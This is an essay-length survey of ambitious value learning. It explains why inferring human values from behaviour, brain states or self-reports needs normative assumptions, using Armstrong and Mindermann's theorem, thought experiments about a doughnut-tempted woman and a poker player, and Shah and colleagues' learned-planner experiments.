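In the one-choice lunch, all nine reward functions can count as equally complex, and a random policy picks each food with probability 1/2. The rule then gives double weight to the three reward functions that favour the doughnut, which raises the probability that she prefers it from 1/3 to 1/2. Her choice is therefore evidence about what she wants, which it was not in the count over 512 planners.

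For longer behaviour, the result depends on how the random policies are drawn. Suppose the woman makes 100 choices between two foods, in a pattern that takes 50 bits to describe. The utility function that rewards her for following exactly this pattern also takes about 50 bits. If every sequence of choices is equally likely, a random policy matches hers with probability 2^(−100), so this copying utility function gets a weight of about 2^50, which can easily be the highest. If simpler policies are more likely, in proportion to 2^(−length), a random policy matches hers with probability of about 2^(−50), and the weight falls to about 1, the same as for the empty utility function. A 20-bit utility function that only one random policy in 2^45 satisfies as well as she does would get a higher weight than either, 2^25. Its negative, under which nearly every random policy does better than she does,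 would get only about 2^(−20).

With a suitable choice of random policies, Kosoy's rule deals with the degenerate pairs and the reversed sign, which a joint simplicity prior over planners and reward functions does not. This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because the rule adds the assumption that people are good at getting what they value. That assumption is least reliable in the cases where ambitious value learning most needs it. If utility functions for salads and for doughnuts are equally simple, the rule repeats the mistake of noisy rationality and implies that the woman who gives in every day wants doughnuts. Similarly, a utility function for a crude stand-in for happiness, such as a count of certain chemical states in the brain, may be much shorter than one that captures happiness as people would understand it after reflection. If ordinary human behaviour serves both about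 equally well, the rule selects the shorter one.

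## Why a more realistic model of the mind still contains value judgements

Kosoy's rule goes wrong about the woman at lunch because it assumes that she is good at getting what she wants. An obvious response is to replace that assumption with better psychology. Researchers could measure how steeply she discounts future rewards, what she notices, how far ahead she plans and when her self-control fails, and build these findings into the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem does not rule this out, since it concerns an observer who knows nothing about the planner. But critics of ambitious value learning also made the stronger claim that even a perfect model of her mind would leave open which parts of it are her values.

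### The argument in four steps

1. A cognitive model, however detailed, predicts what a person will do, and perhaps what will happen in her brain while she does it.
2. To extract her values from the model, somebody has to mark some of its parts as goals and others as errors or limits.
3. Different markings can leave every prediction unchanged.
4. Observations test only predictions, so they cannot favour one marking over another. Whoever does the marking adds something from outside the data.

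The first two steps are premises about what cognitive models are. The theorem proves the third step for behaviour, because any reward function fits a complete policy if the planner is suitable. The fourth step then follows for an observer who sees only behaviour, unless simplicity or some other prior can decide. The argument that simplicity cannot decide rests partly on a conjecture. The theorem does not cover mental processes, since a policy lists only actions, and its proof uses an implausible planner that ignores the reward. Extending the argument to realistic models therefore requires examples in which more than one marking is plausible.

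Competing accounts of which actions are mistakes can be less odd than a reward function with its sign reversed. In a comment on Armstrong's note *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, one reader described someone who drinks coffee every day and has never tried heroin. An AI might decide that drinking coffee is a mistake, because the person would rather not need it to wake up. Or it might decide that avoiding heroin is the mistake, because after trying heroin the person would act like someone who wants it.

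Armstrong and Mindermann's comparison with Hume's gap between what is and what ought to be makes it easy to confuse two gaps. The first is between a woman's behaviour and what she wants. What she wants seems to be a fact about her, like her blood pressure, so this gap is ordinary underdetermination, and a brain scanner might close it. Hume's gap would remain, because her brain contains cravings, plans, habits and regrets, and someone who knew all these facts would still have to decide which of them should guide an AI acting on her behalf. The paper's notation adds to the confusion by using one symbol, R, both for the hidden fact and for what the AI ought to maximise.

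### Three readings of one doughnut

A woman sets out for the salad bar but goes into the doughnut shop instead. A model with hyperbolic discounting that values a doughnut at 6 and a salad at 10 predicts her whole route. There are at least three ways to infer her values from that model.

| What she really wants | What counts as the mistake | What a helpful assistant would do |
|---|---|---|
| The salad, as she planned in the morning | Giving in at the shop door | Plan a route that avoids the shop |
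| The doughnut, as she chose at the door | Making plans that she won't want to keep | Send her to the nearest doughnut shop and stop the reminders |
| Salad when she is far from the shop, a doughnut when she is next to it | Nothing | Leave her alone |

The first reading of Alice's walk, which Evans and colleagues adopt, puts the discounting in the planner. In the second, her real ranking is the one she has at the door, and her morning plan was a bad forecast of it. The third puts the discounting in the reward function. Her reward then depends on where she is standing, and she always takes the step she most wants to take. All three readings use the same arithmetic and predict the same walk on every future day.

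More evidence can make some of these readings less plausible. Suppose she offers to pay a colleague to march her past the shop, and says after lunch that she wishes she had eaten the salad. Most people would then drop the second reading, even though it is consistent with both facts, since someone who makes unrealistic plans may well pay to enforce them and feel sorry when they fail. That account seems strained because people assume that a person who plans, pays and regrets is unlikely to be wrong every time. The assumption is reasonable, but it is a standard for judging people and cannot be found in any record of her lunches.

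Knowing that an agent discounts hyperbolically does not settle which of its rankings to serve. Skalse and Abate describe such an agent deciding whether to join a gym. Before joining, it scores joining and then exercising at 1, going straight home at 0, and joining and then going home at −1. Once it has paid, its preferences change. They point out that there are several ways to formalise hyperbolic discounting, so modelling this agent involves choices that do not arise for agents that discount exponentially, whose preferences stay consistent over time.

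Computer simulations can make this choice hard to see. *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (2018) places artificial agents in a small grid with a doughnut and some kale, and gives an observer the agents' true discount rates. An observer who assumes the agents are rational infers that they like doughnuts, because they eat one whenever they start close to it, and so would give bad advice about whether such an agent would prefer a doughnut or nothing. An observer with a correct model of the agents' planning recovers their preferences quite well. We can tell which inference is correct only because the programmers specified the preferences in advance. If they had instead specified preferences that vary with location and produce the same paths, the observer who assumed rationality could have been right.

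Economists run into the problem with real people. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) compares two ways of measuring how much someone values an option. An experimenter can ask them to choose between it and an alternative, or ask for the value at which they would be indifferent. Both kinds of answer are noisy. If the person's preferences and the noise are the same in both tasks, the two methods should favour the option equally often. When they don't, an analyst who assumes stable preferences will conclude that one task is noisier. In one of its analyses, the paper concludes that choices are noisier. An analyst who assumes equal noise will instead conclude from the same answers that preferences change with the question. The paper considers equal noise a very strong assumption without supporting evidence, but evidence about noise also depends on some view of what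 the person would answer without noise.

### An agent whose whole algorithm is known

The agent in Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* is a button-pressing machine whose workings are fully known. The machine, H, has two buttons, B(0) and B(1), and an outsider has a third, X. H starts by pressing B(0) and switches buttons each time the outsider presses X. Three reward functions give different accounts of what H wants. R(0) counts presses of B(0), R(1) counts presses of B(1), and R(2) counts presses of whichever button X has selected at the time.

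Suppose H runs for ten turns and the outsider presses X once, after the sixth. H presses B(0) six times and B(1) four times, which scores 6 under R(0), 4 under R(1) and 10 under R(2). An assistant that controls X has to know which of these rewards to maximise. It should prevent anyone from pressing X if the reward is R(0), and press X before the first turn if it is R(1). Under R(2) it has no reason to do either, because H scores 10 whether or not X is pressed.

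Several readers thought the example was too simple to matter. One said that H is even less like a human than a thermostat is. Armstrong replied that he meant H as an example, not a proof. Another reader compared H to a retractable pen, which leaves marks on paper until someone presses its button. Nobody asks what the pen values, the reader argued, so perhaps H has no values either and the framework does not apply to it. Armstrong asked what would make the framework applicable, since random considerations can also change many human values that people have not examined closely.

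The pen example is a good objection, because if we know everything about an agent and still can't tell what it values, it may have no values. In the same exchange, a reader suggested that a reward function describes an agent when the agent predicts the consequences of its actions and picks the action that scores best, as a chess program does. H doesn't work like that, but people do at least some of the time. Armstrong accepted the criterion and said his own solution would use it.

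Even a chess program's goal can be unclear. Armstrong imagined a program that rarely gives up its bishops. Its goal might be to keep them, or it might be to win, with a programmer's mistake setting the value of a bishop too high. Anyone can read that value in the source code, but calling it a mistake requires some idea of what the program is for.

### Looking inside the head

In the 1970s, philosophers studied a similar problem, which they called *radical interpretation*. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes two classic versions. In Donald Davidson's, the interpreter tries to work out someone's beliefs, desires and meanings from the facts about their behaviour. In David Lewis's, the interpreter starts from all the physical facts about the person. The paper adds *computational interpretation*, which starts from the algorithm a system is running,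 its current states and the relevant facts about its environment. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem concerns Davidson's starting point, and a researcher who hopes to find a person's values in their brain has much more information than that.

An appendix to Armstrong and Mindermann's paper shows how much the extra information can help. Alice is playing poker against Bob. The shared cards are the seven of hearts, the tens of clubs and spades, the queen of clubs and the king of diamonds, and she holds two more kings. Of the 990 pairs of cards Bob could hold, only the other two tens would beat her, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice can call or fold, and she calls.

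Alice may want money, or she may be attracted to Bob and hope to flatter him by letting him win a large pot. In this hand of poker, the two reward functions are exact negatives of each other. She may be running either of two short algorithms.

| | How Alice estimates her chance of winning | When she calls |
|---|---|---|
| First algorithm | From her own cards and the shared cards | If the estimate is above one half |
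| Second algorithm | From how Bob is behaving | If the estimate is below one half |

With the first algorithm, she thinks she will almost certainly win and calls to win the money. With the second, she takes Bob's confidence as a sign that he has the tens, and calls in order to lose. She calls in both cases, so in this respect the algorithm inside her head does provide evidence about what she wants that a single action does not.

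However, the evidence depends on the labels. In both algorithms, the programmer has labelled a number as Alice's chance of winning. If that number in the second algorithm instead stands for Bob's chance of winning, the same code describes a player who wants money, thinks Bob's confidence is a bluff, and calls because she expects to beat him. Armstrong and Mindermann identify this as the old problem of *symbol grounding*, which is how a symbol inside a system comes to mean something outside it. A brain has no labels, so the researcher must supply all of them.

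Watching more hands would help a researcher check whether the number tends to be high when Alice wins or when Bob does. If it closely matches Alice's results, hardly anyone would say that it stands for Bob's. But human beliefs often match the facts poorly, and a number that matches them poorly could be a bad estimate of one thing or a fair estimate of another. To decide which, the researcher needs a view about how wrong Alice is likely to be, but the inspection was supposed to reveal how rational she is. In a footnote, Armstrong and Mindermann agree that people could tell what a human Alice wanted, for instance by watching her play when she knows Bob's cards, but they think that anyone who does this is already making a great many normative assumptions.

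### Biases as economical thinking

*Resource rationality* offers a way to avoid sorting a person's thoughts into goals and errors. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) describes it as an approach in which the theorist adds a penalty for thinking to the agent's utility function. The agent then picks the decision rule with the best results after subtracting that penalty. A habit or rule of thumb that looks foolish in isolation can be the best use of a limited brain. Some AI safety proposals use the idea because the people whom AI systems must serve have limited cognitive abilities and may not even have rational preferences.

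Suppose that walking past the doughnut shop takes self-control, which reduces the woman's utility by 5 units. The salad is then worth 10 − 5 = 5 to her, less than the doughnut's 6, so the doughnut is her best choice and she has no bias left to correct. But an assistant still has to know what the 5 units represent. If they represent the effort that self-control takes in a limited brain, the assistant should spare her that effort, for example by having the salad delivered, and she will enjoy the full 10. If they represent the disappointment of missing something she loves, she will still be disappointed when the salad is delivered. The theory puts both terms into one utility function, and somebody has to decide which of them to satisfy and which to work around.

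Armstrong and Mindermann accept that resource rationality could redefine many biases as optimal in some ancestral environment and could supply priors over human planners. They object that this seems extremely difficult in practice, and that it assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which is certainly false. The second objection applies only to theorists who derive the goals from evolution. Those who start from other goals, such as health or enjoyment, avoid it, but they have chosen those goals themselves. Resource rationality looks more useful for narrowing the range of plausible planners than for replacing the judgement about what people want.

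### Reward signals in the brain

Human brains learn partly from reward, so a neuroscientist might be able to read the reward function from the brain. In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Kaj Sotala (2016) suggested something similar: human values are concepts that group together situations in which a person received rewards, and the positive or negative feelings attached to those concepts encode at least part of how much the brain values them. But he had to account for the finding that "wanting" and "liking" depend on distinct neural processes. An intervention can suppress either without affecting the other, and someone can crave a thing without enjoying it.

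Sotala focused on liking because he had an intuition that the values people like are the ones that matter to them, while wanting without liking is closer to an undesired compulsion. He described this as a preliminary conjecture. Most people would probably share his intuition about compulsions. But the neuroscience established only that liking and wanting are two processes, and he used a judgement about what makes a life go well to choose between them.

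In *AI Alignment and Human Reward* (2021), Patrick Butlin considered whether an AI should aim at human reward functions. He defined a person's reward function as their innate disposition to treat certain stimuli as valuable for the purpose of learning. It assigns positive value to food and some kinds of social contact, while a taste for ice cream or fondness for a particular friend is learned. Reward functions are an attractive target because a person's other values develop from them and depend on circumstances. A life rich in reward might also be a good one, with plenty of food, good relationships, little physical suffering and, if progress in learning is itself rewarding, knowledge and growing abilities.

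Butlin then gave three reasons for pessimism. First, in the standard theory, reward reaches the agent from its environment, but animals generate their reward signals inside their own brains. If the "agent" is only the part of the brain that receives the signal, electrical stimulation could produce a life of very high reward. Second, nobody is sure how pleasure relates to reward. If they are the same thing, a life of pleasant simulated experience would count as highly rewarding. Third, people seem to use several learning systems, which may have different reward functions. The framework may also be a poor model of how people choose.

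Experiments could settle some of this, such as how many learning systems there are, but not whether reward is the right target, because Butlin's test for a target is whether a life that scored highly on it would be good for the person living it. He applied the test using philosophers' lists of goods, such as friendship and achievement, and the common view that a life of simulated experience would not be good. Even if neuroscientists found a single reward function, they would still need something like this test before giving that function to an AI. Sara Aronowitz, in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* (2024), also doubts that values can simply be read out of the brain. Brains may represent both the expected value of actions and the intrinsic reward of outcomes, but she argues that neither is a complete account of a person's values.

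In 2024, John Wentworth and David Lorell argued that reward signals are evidence from which people learn about their values, not the values themselves. *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* compares values to a fictional character. People can discover things about Harry Potter and hold mistaken beliefs about him, although they see him only through words on a page or pictures on a screen. Similarly, they can learn about their own values through reward signals and can be wrong about them.

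This account explains why people often say that they were wrong about what they wanted. It also avoids having to name one part of the brain as the seat of value. But someone still has to decide how to interpret the signals. When the woman bites into the doughnut, the burst of reward may show that she values doughnuts, or it may be a response to sugar that she would have whatever she valued. Two observers who start with different views about this can receive the same signals for years and still disagree.

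### Asking people where they went wrong

The woman could supply the missing information by telling the observer which of her choices she regards as mistakes. Her judgements have some authority because the life is hers, but they vary with things that seem to have nothing to do with her values.

In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky used the Allais paradox to study which choices people judge to be rational. In the standard version, a person first chooses between a certain million dollars and a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of one million, a 10 per cent chance of five million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. They then choose between an 11 per cent chance of one million and a 10 per cent chance of five million. Many people take the certain million in the first case and the five-million gamble in the second. That combination violates a standard axiom of decision theory, because the second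 choice is just the first with an 89 per cent chance of one million removed from both options. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, Slovic and Tversky found that people disagreed about which answers were rational, and that some participants reversed their earlier verdicts when the researchers argued for one of the answers.

Armstrong and Mindermann also cite a 1984 study by Joan Miller, which found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Miller attributed this to their cultures' different ideas of the person. A 1983 study by Howard Schuman and Jacob Ludwig found that the order of survey questions can change people's answers about their own values. Other work describes a bias blind spot, which is people's failure to see their own biases. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that any account of a person's errors contains information about whoever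 gives it, including their culture, their personality and how they were asked.

These findings differ in how much they prove. Miller's study concerns how people explain conduct, which is quite different from what they would call irrational. The effect of question order shows that verdicts are unstable, but a careful interviewer could ask the questions in several orders and look for answers that stay the same. The Allais result is the most relevant because it concerns verdicts about rationality. But a participant who is persuaded by a good argument may have learned something, in which case the later verdict is the better one. To conclude this, an observer has to distinguish good arguments from mere pressure, and can't use the participant's verdicts to do so because those verdicts are what changed.

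### How people manage to read one another

People routinely work out each other's goals, mostly without trouble. Sotala describes a test called Less Is More, in which a child points to a tray of five treats or a tray of two and receives the treats on the other tray. Three-year-olds often point to the five, even though they understand the rule. An observer who trusted their choices would conclude that they prefer fewer treats. Sotala thinks it safe to presume that they were not happy with the result, and few parents would disagree. This agreement would be hard to explain if every interpretation of behaviour were equally good.

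Armstrong and Mindermann themselves raise the objection that people succeed at reading each other's goals. Because their theorem applies to human observers as well as to machines, they infer that people must share assumptions, beyond a preference for simplicity, that they did not learn from observation. They call these *normative assumptions* because the assumptions concern which reward functions are likely and what counts as approximately rational behaviour. Human success at reading goals is therefore compatible with the theorem. It is also good news for value learning, since it means that usable assumptions exist and that billions of people already have them.

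An observer trying to infer someone's values needs some assumption that the data do not supply. The theorem proves this for behaviour, and the examples of H and Alice make it plausible for what goes on inside the mind. This alone is not very alarming. Predicting that the sun will rise tomorrow also requires an assumption that no observation can justify, namely that the future will resemble the past, and nobody hesitates to build that into a machine. However, designers will soon notice a bad assumption about the future because it leads to bad predictions, whereas a machine can go on predicting perfectly with a bad assumption about values.

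The other claim is that the needed assumption is hard to state. If true, this would be a much bigger problem for ambitious value learning, but the evidence for it is weaker. Armstrong and Mindermann compare judgements of irrationality to social skills, which feel simple to people but are very complicated to write as an algorithm. The comparison is persuasive evidence that the assumption is hard to write down as rules. But engineers have often trained machines on examples to do things that nobody could write rules for, such as recognising faces. A system might likewise learn to recognise mistakes from enough human judgements about mistakes. Its designers would still be assuming that those judgements are right, but they could state that assumption in a sentence.

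Some people have looked for assumptions that are both short and weak. One reader of Armstrong's essay proposed assuming only that people learn. In the reader's example, a toddler is repeatedly offered a cupcake and a cricket. At first the toddler eats the cricket and cries, but by the fiftieth time the toddler reliably takes the cupcake and smiles. An observer can infer that the toddler prefers the cupcake without assuming that the toddler was ever rational. The proposal handles beginners' errors well, but it does worse with the smoker and the doughnut eater, whose lapses may well become more frequent with practice. The reader saw a version of this problem and warned that people may not prefer everything that can be predicted from their patterns of behaviour.

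Other assumptions are so familiar that researchers may not notice making them. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) argues that the framework of utility maximisation is itself value-laden, and that researchers who adopt it often leave its philosophical commitments unstated. Defenders of the framework can point out that a utility function over whole histories commits them to nothing, because it can represent any behaviour. But such a function also gives an AI no guidance about how to improve on what people already do. To get guidance, researchers have to restrict the function, for example by letting it depend on what a woman eats but not where she eats it. That restriction rules out the interpretation that she wants different lunches in different places.

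It is also unclear how far people's skill at reading goals extends. Evans and colleagues relied on it only for simple, familiar everyday situations, but an ambitious value learner would have to interpret people's wishes in circumstances that nobody has met. Sotala gives an example from American law, which once held that a landowner also owned the air above the land, to an indefinite height. After the aeroplane was invented, someone had to decide whether landowners could forbid flights overhead. Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1946. Sotala suggests that the new rule seemed acceptable because it opened up air travel without taking much from landowners. Their behaviour before there were aeroplanes could not have shown whether they cared about the sky itself or only about being left in peace on the ground.

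## Assuming the bias or learning it, and the conclusion drawn in 2018 and 2019

Researchers can assume a model of particular human biases, as Evans and colleagues did with hyperbolic discounting, or they can have a machine learn the biases from data together with the reward function, which lets them assume less. Shah examined both options in his sequence *Value Learning*, which ran from late 2018 to February 2019. By then he had himself tried to learn biases from data in experiments at Berkeley.

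### Why a wrong model can predict well

Shah expected any hand-written model of human bias to be incomplete and inaccurate. He still thought that it would do better than assuming people are optimal, and that researchers could improve it as they noticed its failures. He reprinted two essays from early 2017 by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, one written with Evans, to show why the remaining errors matter more than they seem to.

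Steinhardt's *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* calls a model well-specified if some setting of its parameters matches the true distribution of the data, and misspecified if no setting does. In a well-specified model, the parameters that predict best converge to the true ones as data accumulates, given some technical conditions. A misspecified model has no true parameters, and the parameters that predict best depend on where the data came from.

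Steinhardt illustrates this with a straight line fitted to a curve. If the true relationship is y = x², the best line for data with x between 0 and 1 has a slope of 1, and the best line for data with x between 2 and 3 has a slope of 5. Within its own range, neither line is off by more than about 0.17. At x = 5 the true value is 25, but the flatter line predicts about 4.8 and the steeper one about 18.8. A million more points from the same range would not change either line much. Misspecification therefore differs from overfitting, in which a model fits noise because it has too little data, and more data helps.

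Value learning is harder still, because nobody observes a utility function directly. Steinhardt's example is a shopper who likes cold drinks on warm days, in a dataset that does not record the temperature. Suppose the shopper buys a cold drink on 90 per cent of warm days and 10 per cent of cold ones, and half the days are warm. Cold drinks are then chosen half the time, so a noisily rational model without temperature would represent the shopper as indifferent. It would predict the year's total correctly but greatly underestimate purchases in a heatwave. If the data includes something that varies with the weather, such as the month, the model may attribute the preference to that instead, so the variable it labels "utility" need not match what the shopper wants.

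Steinhardt suggested a stricter test, in which a model has to predict well both in the situations that supplied its data and in many others that could have arisen. To pass, the model would have to get right any feature of a utility function that would change someone's actions in one of those situations. He admitted that it was unclear how to train a model to pass, since nobody observes situations that did not occur. One reader replied that an AI able to learn human values would have to be a capable scientist, and would abandon the straight line once the data showed a curve. That reply addresses wrong models that eventually predict badly, but not models that have the wrong values and keep predicting well.

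### Closed cafés, late papers and boring days

In *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Evans and Steinhardt listed ways IRL can go wrong. Some come from misjudging what a person knows. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, an observer who assumes they knew this infers that they wanted a walk. If someone keeps forgetting a password, an observer who assumes they remember it infers that they intend to keep resetting it. Other errors come from misjudging what a person can do. If the observer wrongly believes that an action was available, the person seems to place a high value on avoiding it. Even recognising an action can involve a judgement about values. When a pilot hits back at an attacker by reflex, software that labels this as an ordinary action treats it as evidence of what the pilot wants.

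They also simulated a procrastinator who has nine days to do a tedious job, such as writing a paper. Doing the work lowers her utility by 1, the finished paper is worth R, and finishing early is very slightly better than finishing late. A fully rational person would do the work on the first day or not at all, but she waits until the last day. After six days, an observer that assumes noisy rationality is very confident that R is less than 1, which would mean she doesn't care enough about the paper to write it. When she does write it, the observer explains the whole sequence as noise, and its estimate of R returns to roughly where it began. An observer that also considers hyperbolic discounting never becomes confident that she doesn't care. Adding a bias to the model therefore helps, provided the researcher has thought of the right one.

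Small errors in a model of human planning matter more when plans are long. Suppose someone does a boring job for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which they enjoy boring jobs predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A model that has the right goal but gets two days of the plan wrong predicts only 98, so a learning algorithm that selects for accurate prediction will infer the wrong values. Evans and Steinhardt thought it reasonable to object that someone working towards a goal does the boring job differently from someone who enjoys it, and that a model with the right goal could predict those details. But they pointed to a precedent in language modelling, where models that built in the tree structure described by linguistic theory predicted the next word worse than models that treated language as a simple sequence.

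The available data may also not show long-term plans. Websites hold short records of many people, and their longer records of individuals cover only what happens online. For example, the data include a student's visits to the course notes but probably not the exam or the job it led to. Shah noted that this kind of worry disappears if the observer has the person's complete policy.

Their last example remains a problem even then. Bob is a long-term smoker who would go on smoking even if a universally effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks or believes he would relapse anyway. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour accurately in a wide range of hypothetical situations, so it would do well on Steinhardt's stricter test. Evans and Steinhardt still think an assistant should not offer him cigarettes at random moments. They say people reject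 the theory because of their experience of addiction and insight into what others value, and that this knowledge is hard to write as a formal assumption. In the café and late-paper examples the model leaves out a fact, but no further fact about Bob's behaviour would settle whether he values smoking.

When Daniel Filan interviewed Shah for the podcast AXRP in December 2020, Filan objected that the rest of a person's behavior could correct such mistakes. An AI that sees someone eat cake will also see them fasten a seat belt, he said, and can infer that they care about staying alive. Shah replied that an AI that assumes people act optimally would instead infer that they mind dying in violent accidents but not dying from the effects of eating cake. Such an AI can always explain an inconsistency by adding another distinction to the reward function.

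### Learning the planner with a neural network

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the planner itself instead of choosing a bias model. Shah had begun the project more than a year before the paper came out, after joining the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley. He suspected that Armstrong and Mindermann's proof, like other No Free Lunch theorems, had little bearing on what machine learning can do in practice.

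Their planner is a value iteration network, a neural network that takes a description of the environment and a reward function and produces a policy. Its layers imitate a standard planning algorithm, which estimates how good each square of a grid is from the reward there and the estimates for nearby squares. The algorithm repeats this calculation so that distant rewards count too. With the reward function fixed, training can adjust the network until it reproduces the observed behaviour, including its biases. Training can also keep the network fixed and adjust the reward function until the network's output matches the behaviour.

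All versions assume that a person plans the same way in similar environments, so a single network has to model the person's planning in every grid. The paper acknowledges that this is a strong assumption, since people may have different biases in different tasks. Shah told Filan that he could not formally define "the same way", because a planner with a separate rule for each environment is technically still one planner. In practice he relied on neural networks' tendency to find simple solutions. The assumption does not rule out inferring the reward with its sign reversed, because someone who minimises reward can do so just as consistently as someone who maximises it.

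The researchers therefore added a further assumption, and tried two alternatives. One was that the observer already knows the reward function for some tasks. They trained the network on 7,000 policies with known rewards, held it fixed, and then used it to infer the rewards behind another 1,000. Filan thought this assumption less unrealistic than it sounds, because economists sometimes pay people in lottery tickets, and two tickets are worth exactly twice as much as one to anyone who maximises expected utility.

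The alternative was to assume that people are close to optimal. The network first learned to imitate 7,000 simulated optimal agents, and training then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit 8,000 policies of the person under study. Only this starting point kept the network's planning near optimal. Filan suggested explicitly penalising the network for moving away from optimal planning. Shah, who had used the first approach that occurred to him, agreed that this looked better.

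### What the experiments found

The "people" in the experiments were programs moving around random grids of 14 by 14 squares. Seven squares carried rewards or penalties, and a step could move the program sideways by accident. There were six kinds of program, one unbiased and five with a bias: naive hyperbolic discounting, sophisticated hyperbolic discounting, short-sighted planning, overconfidence that each step would go as intended, or underconfidence about this. Each kind had two versions, one that always took the action it judged best and one with Boltzmann noise in its choices, for a total of twelve programs.

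As baselines, the researchers also inferred rewards by assuming that every agent was optimal, or that every agent was Boltzmann-rational. They used the same type of network, trained on simulated agents of the assumed kind, so that any difference would come from the assumption. They scored each method by letting a perfect planner pursue the inferred reward function and measuring what share of the maximum true reward it collected. In the table, the last column gives the average that Shah and colleagues reported, and the other columns average their results separately for programs with and without noise.

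| Method | Without noise | With noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned planner, some rewards known | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| Learned planner, starting from optimal | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Network that assumes Boltzmann rationality | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| Network that assumes optimality | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
| Learned planner with neither extra assumption | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
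| Exact planner that assumes optimality | 95.8% | 48.1% | 71.9% |

On average, both ways of learning the planner beat both fixed assumptions, as the researchers had predicted, but the advantage looks smaller when the results with and without noise are separated. Without noise, the learned planners did about as well as a network that simply assumed optimality, even though five of the six programs were biased. With noise, the planner that started from optimal was only one point ahead of the Boltzmann assumption. The method that knew some rewards had a clear advantage only on the noisy hyperbolic discounters, where it scored over 98 per cent and the Boltzmann assumption scored between 74 and 78. On the other four noisy programs, both averaged about 89.

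Learning the planner was therefore useful mainly because the researchers did not have to know in advance which fixed assumption would fail. A wrong assumption could lose most of the possible reward. For example, assuming optimality for a program that had no bias but chose noisily recovered only 8.5 per cent of it.

### The network's errors and the missing assumption

To measure the loss from using a neural network, the researchers replaced it with an exact planning algorithm. For an optimal program, the exact planner obtained 98.1 per cent of the maximum reward, compared with 86.9 per cent for the learned planner with known rewards and 88.5 per cent for the one that started from optimal. (The paper's main text gives 86.2 per cent instead of the 88.5 per cent result, but its detailed results list that figure for a variant that trains the planner and the rewards in turn.) Using the network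 therefore reduced the reward by about ten percentage points. Without noise, even an exact planner that wrongly assumed biased programs to be optimal did better on average than either learned planner. With noise, it no longer did better, and the researchers did not test an exact planner designed for noisy choices.

Without an assumption to deal with it, underdetermination was the much larger problem. When the method had neither known rewards nor an optimal starting point, its score fell from above 86 per cent to 2.6 per cent, about what a random reward function would earn on these grids. Yet this version predicted behaviour best. On new grids with the walls moved, it predicted 72.4 per cent of the optimal program's moves, compared with 63.6 per cent for the planner that started from optimal. The exact planner predicted only 25.7 per cent of those moves but recovered nearly all of the reward.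 All the prediction scores are lowered because several moves are often equally good, but choosing between these methods by predictive accuracy would still have meant picking the one that recovered the least reward.

A better network could recover the ten points, and according to the paper, progress on such planners should make the method more practical. It would not help with underdetermination, because a better network can also fit a wrong explanation better. A fairly mild assumption did help with underdetermination, which is some evidence for Shah's suspicion that the proof matters less in practice than in theory. However, he had no convincing explanation of why training that started near a maximiser did not end at a minimiser.

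The tests were also easier than real value learning would be. The assumption that people are close to optimal was roughly true of most of the programs because the researchers had built them that way. Shah told Filan that a method mostly needed to find the square with the highest reward, since that largely determined the best policy. Filan pointed out that many human biases are false beliefs about the world, whereas these experiments put the bias in the planning. The paper names the lack of real people and real tasks as a core limitation. It recommends that methods for the foreseeable future combine some flexibility to learn from data with some use of biases that psychologists already know.

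### What Shah left open in November 2018

Shah ended the sequence's part on ambitious value learning with an essay of 11 November 2018, *Future directions for ambitious value learning* (Shah, 2018). He accepted that value learning needs additional assumptions and that any specific bias model would be wrong, but he did not conclude that the project was impossible, since researchers could still look for a good enough utility function even if their methods would clearly never find the true one. He declined to judge how feasible the current approaches were, because it is hard to assess a developing idea from what its proponents have written so far.

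He also allowed that the outcome might still be good if the bias model was "not too misspecified", but he did not say in the essay how much error would be too much. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, found that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

Several of the directions Shah listed were other kinds of assumptions. Researchers could study how planning is structured in people's heads. They could tell the AI that regret is a bad sign, or that people lie about their values much as they lie about facts. Shah was optimistic about assuming that what people say and what they do should mostly agree, with rules for when they don't. He knew of no work that tried to resolve such conflicts. For example, if a woman says she wants salad but eats doughnuts, the rule would determine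 which one an assistant orders for her lunch.

Another approach was to accept a slightly wrong utility function and optimise it less aggressively. A *quantilizer* ranks possible actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top few per cent. Suppose an assistant considers 1,000 plans, one of which ranks first only because of an error in the utility function. A maximiser always picks that plan, while a quantilizer that draws from the top 10 per cent picks it one time in a hundred. This limits the damage from a few badly overrated plans, but not from an error that affects most of the top hundred, such as treating doughnuts as what everyone wants most.

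### Why uncertainty does not remove the problem

CHAI had become known for designing AI systems that are uncertain about what people want, so Shah expected readers to ask whether uncertainty would help. *Future directions for ambitious value learning* answers by supposing that the AI has already learned everything it can about the utility function. It may still be unsure, with a probability P(Uᵢ) for each candidate Uᵢ. To choose between outcomes, it takes the average

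Ū(outcome) = the sum over i of P(Uᵢ) × Uᵢ(outcome),

and maximises Ū. But Ū is itself a single utility function, so the AI behaves exactly like one that was certain of Ū from the start, and every earlier problem returns.

Suppose an assistant gives a probability of 0.7 to the view that a salad is worth 10 to the woman and a doughnut 6, and 0.3 to the view that the salad is worth 5 and the doughnut 8. The average is 8.5 for the salad and 6.6 for the doughnut, so it orders salad. If each view is paired with a suitable planner, both fit everything she does, so watching more lunches won't change the 0.7 and the 0.3, which come from the assistant's initial assumptions. If every view is wrong, the average will usually be wrong too.

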